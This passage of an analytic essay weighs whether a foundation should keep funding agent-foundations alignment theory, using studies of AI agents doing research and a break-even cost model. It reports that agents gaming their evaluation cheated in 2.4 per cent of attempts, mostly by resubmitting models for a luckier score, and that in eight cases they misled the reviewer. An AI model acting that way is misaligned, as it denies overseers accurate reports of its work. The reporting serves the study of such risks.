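Chen and colleagues also tried a practical version of the successor problem by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65 per cent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The result is impressive for so little work, but it covers only the ten faults. As with Moser and colleagues' gate, a good score on the audit doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

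The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Mostly they resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the reviewer about what they were doing. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to work that people find hard to judge, which would include most of agent foundations. They cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and others that automated researchers can be more dangerous on such work, because errors may go unnoticed.

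The attempts were also very similar. For the tendency to agree with users' mistakes, 98 per cent of the proposed methods used the same basic technique. This fits Trammell's worry that many copies of one model will repeat one another's work.

### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more freedom. They took one research question from each of two unpublished machine learning papers and asked agents to write a paper on each that was good enough for a leading conference. Each agent had six days and could rent computers for its experiments, but couldn't look up the answers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

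The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. One agent was supposed to design a detector for changes in a model's input data. It tried and rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours. With about 110 hours left, it settled on arguing that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

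AI reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of looking for a better approach. A theorist faces a similar choice whenever a proof fails, because the theorem may be false, the definition may be wrong, or she may need another month. An agent that always concluded that the theorem was false could abandon a good line of research.

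Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written what they were grading, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit something, even if they found nothing worth reporting. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but stronger models may already do better.

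### Proving theorems and choosing concepts

One AI system can apparently solve problems that have been open for decades, while another can't write an acceptable paper on a question that took people some months. This may be partly because the model used for mathematics was newer. Another reason is that most famous open problems are stated exactly, so the solver knows what would count as an answer, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide that for themselves.

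Agent foundations includes both kinds of work:

| Task | What theorists have already fixed | How people could check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fill a known gap in a proof about trust | The definitions and the conclusion | A computer checks the proof |
| Find a procedure for heuristic arguments, or prove that none exists | A list of conditions, some of them informal | Partly by computer, once the conditions are exact |
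| Replace an unjustifiable assumption in a theorem | The conclusion | A computer checks the proof, and people judge whether a real program could meet the assumption |
| Define "safe water" for a successor that describes the world in different terms | Very little | People judge the definition |

The foundation could give tasks like the first to an AI system now. Theorists probably spend more of their time on tasks like the last two, where a correct proof settles only part of the question.

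Even a computer-checked proof may not prove what people think it does. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, along with a computer-checked version in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version didn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, but by a different proof. A mismatch in a theorem about successor AI systems could be much worse, if the computer had checked one definition of safety and the engineers had read another.

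AI systems may learn to choose concepts too. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected the model had come up with some of the questions it answered, because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of questions so specialised or so contrary to what experts believed. It says OpenAI didn't reply when a magazine asked. Finding a good question in an established branch of mathematics is easier than inventing a useful concept of trust, but it is a step in that direction.

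AI systems could also help people choose definitions. A theorist could propose a definition in the morning, ask a model what follows from it, and learn by the evening that it allows the procrastination paradox, so she would discard bad definitions much sooner. The mathematician Terence Tao expects this sort of division of labour, with people doing the creative parts and AI most of the technical work, according to an article quoted by Willison (2026). If theorists have progressed slowly mainly because each failed definition takes them a year, such help could greatly shorten the serial part of the work.

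### Who would judge AI-written theory

If a ban on superintelligence left weaker AI systems to work on alignment, as Kidd imagined, people who already knew agent foundations could judge what those systems produced. Lucassen found this the most persuasive reason for funding the subject. He thought its strength depended on how much of the remaining work needs new concepts, rather than routine work with existing ones, and on how quickly people lose the ability to judge concepts as these move beyond what people have developed themselves. He was reluctant to bet on this argument because he found both very hard to know.

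Mathematicians are already struggling to understand proofs produced by AI. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and check the solution. Mathematicians were still trying to follow the proof about two months later. A mathematician in Australia couldn't understand one of the 722 manuscripts, even though it dealt with a favourite problem. OpenAI also says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of modern physics, is mathematically sound. Five physicists are deciding what to do with the 1,147-page proof and want to be convinced that it is correct before anyone publishes it.

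The independent mathematicians who advise OpenAI wrote that machine-made arguments don't remove the need for human understanding and collective checking (Exame, *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada*, 2026). Many thousands of people can do this work in mathematics, but agent foundations may have only between 4 and 40. If an AI system produced a hundred papers on trust in 2029, those few researchers would need years to read them.

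This argument supports keeping theorists more than it supports keeping their present research programme. They would need to spend part of their time reading AI-written theory and learning where it tends to go wrong. Trainees who learned to do this well would be nearly as useful as seniors. The argument fails if AI systems learn to explain their work well enough for any good mathematician to judge it, or if the new concepts soon become too hard even for the experts.

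### Adding AI to the break-even rule

Let r be the probability that, on long timelines, AI systems would recover in time the research that the foundation loses by closing its programme. The restart cost R stays the same, but the foundation now expects to lose only (1 − r) of Δq·V. It should keep the programme if

p > C / (R + (1 − r)·Δq·V)

The earlier example had C = 1, R = 0.5 and Δq·V = 4.5. If r is 0.8, the expected loss of research falls from 4.5 to 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9. The probability of long timelines needed to justify keeping the theorists then rises from 0.2 to

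1 / (0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.71

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured r. But the foundation put the probability of long timelines at 10 to 40 per cent, so on these figures it should close the programme. Even at 40 per cent, it should close the programme if r is above about 0.56.

Nesov's argument adds a benefit on short timelines. Let h be what the agenda is worth as a hand-off if AI arrives soon, and write L for the whole loss on long timelines, R + (1 − r)·Δq·V. The foundation should keep the programme if

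p × L + (1 − p) × h > C

As long as L is greater than h, this is the same as

p > (C − h) / (L − h)

If h is 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.71 to (1 − 0.5) / (1.4 − 0.5) ≈ 0.56.

| Chance that AI recovers the lost work (r) | Threshold with no hand-off value | Threshold if the hand-off is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
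| 0.9 | More than 1, so close it | More than 1, so close it |

Nesov intended the argument to work without long timelines. In this example, that requires h to be at least 1, meaning the hand-off alone does at least as much good as spending the whole budget elsewhere.

Most of the replies to him are about things that make h smaller. Let u be the chance that anyone gives the agenda to an AI system, and d the chance that it points in the right direction. If G is the benefit when it does and H the harm when it doesn't, then

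h = u × (d × G − (1 − d) × H)

With u = 0.5, d = 0.6, G = 2 and H = 0.5, h is 0.5. If company leaders ignored the subject and outsiders lost access to good models, u might fall to 0.1, which would lower h to 0.1. If d were only 0.2, the expected harm would cancel the expected benefit, so the hand-off would be worth nothing.

A value of 0.8 for r is probably too high for work that depends on choosing concepts. On long timelines, AI that can do most intellectual work is by definition at least ten years away, so for r to be that high, alignment theory would have to be easier for AI than most other intellectual work. The 722 manuscripts make that believable for proofs, but Kirgis and colleagues' results make it harder to believe for open-ended research. The value of r also depends on why timelines are long. It could be high under a ban on superintelligence, because people might have capable AI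 assistants for many years, but it would be low if AI had stalled because it couldn't do original research. If AI systems can recover the work only with experts to judge it, closing the programme itself lowers r.

The same calculation is kinder to a small team. In the earlier example, keeping two theorists cost 0.4 units and reduced the loss on long timelines from 5 to 2. Suppose that 0.2 of the remaining 2 is restart cost and 1.8 is lost research. With r at 0.8, the loss is 1.4 if the foundation keeps nobody and 0.2 + 0.36 = 0.56 if it keeps two, so the two theorists save 0.84. If they can also supply 0.3 of the 0.5 that the hand-off is worth, because two people can write down the open questions and judge some of the answers, keeping them is worthwhile when p is above

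(0.4 − 0.3) / (0.84 − 0.3) ≈ 0.19

If they could supply only 0.1 of it, the threshold would be about 0.41.
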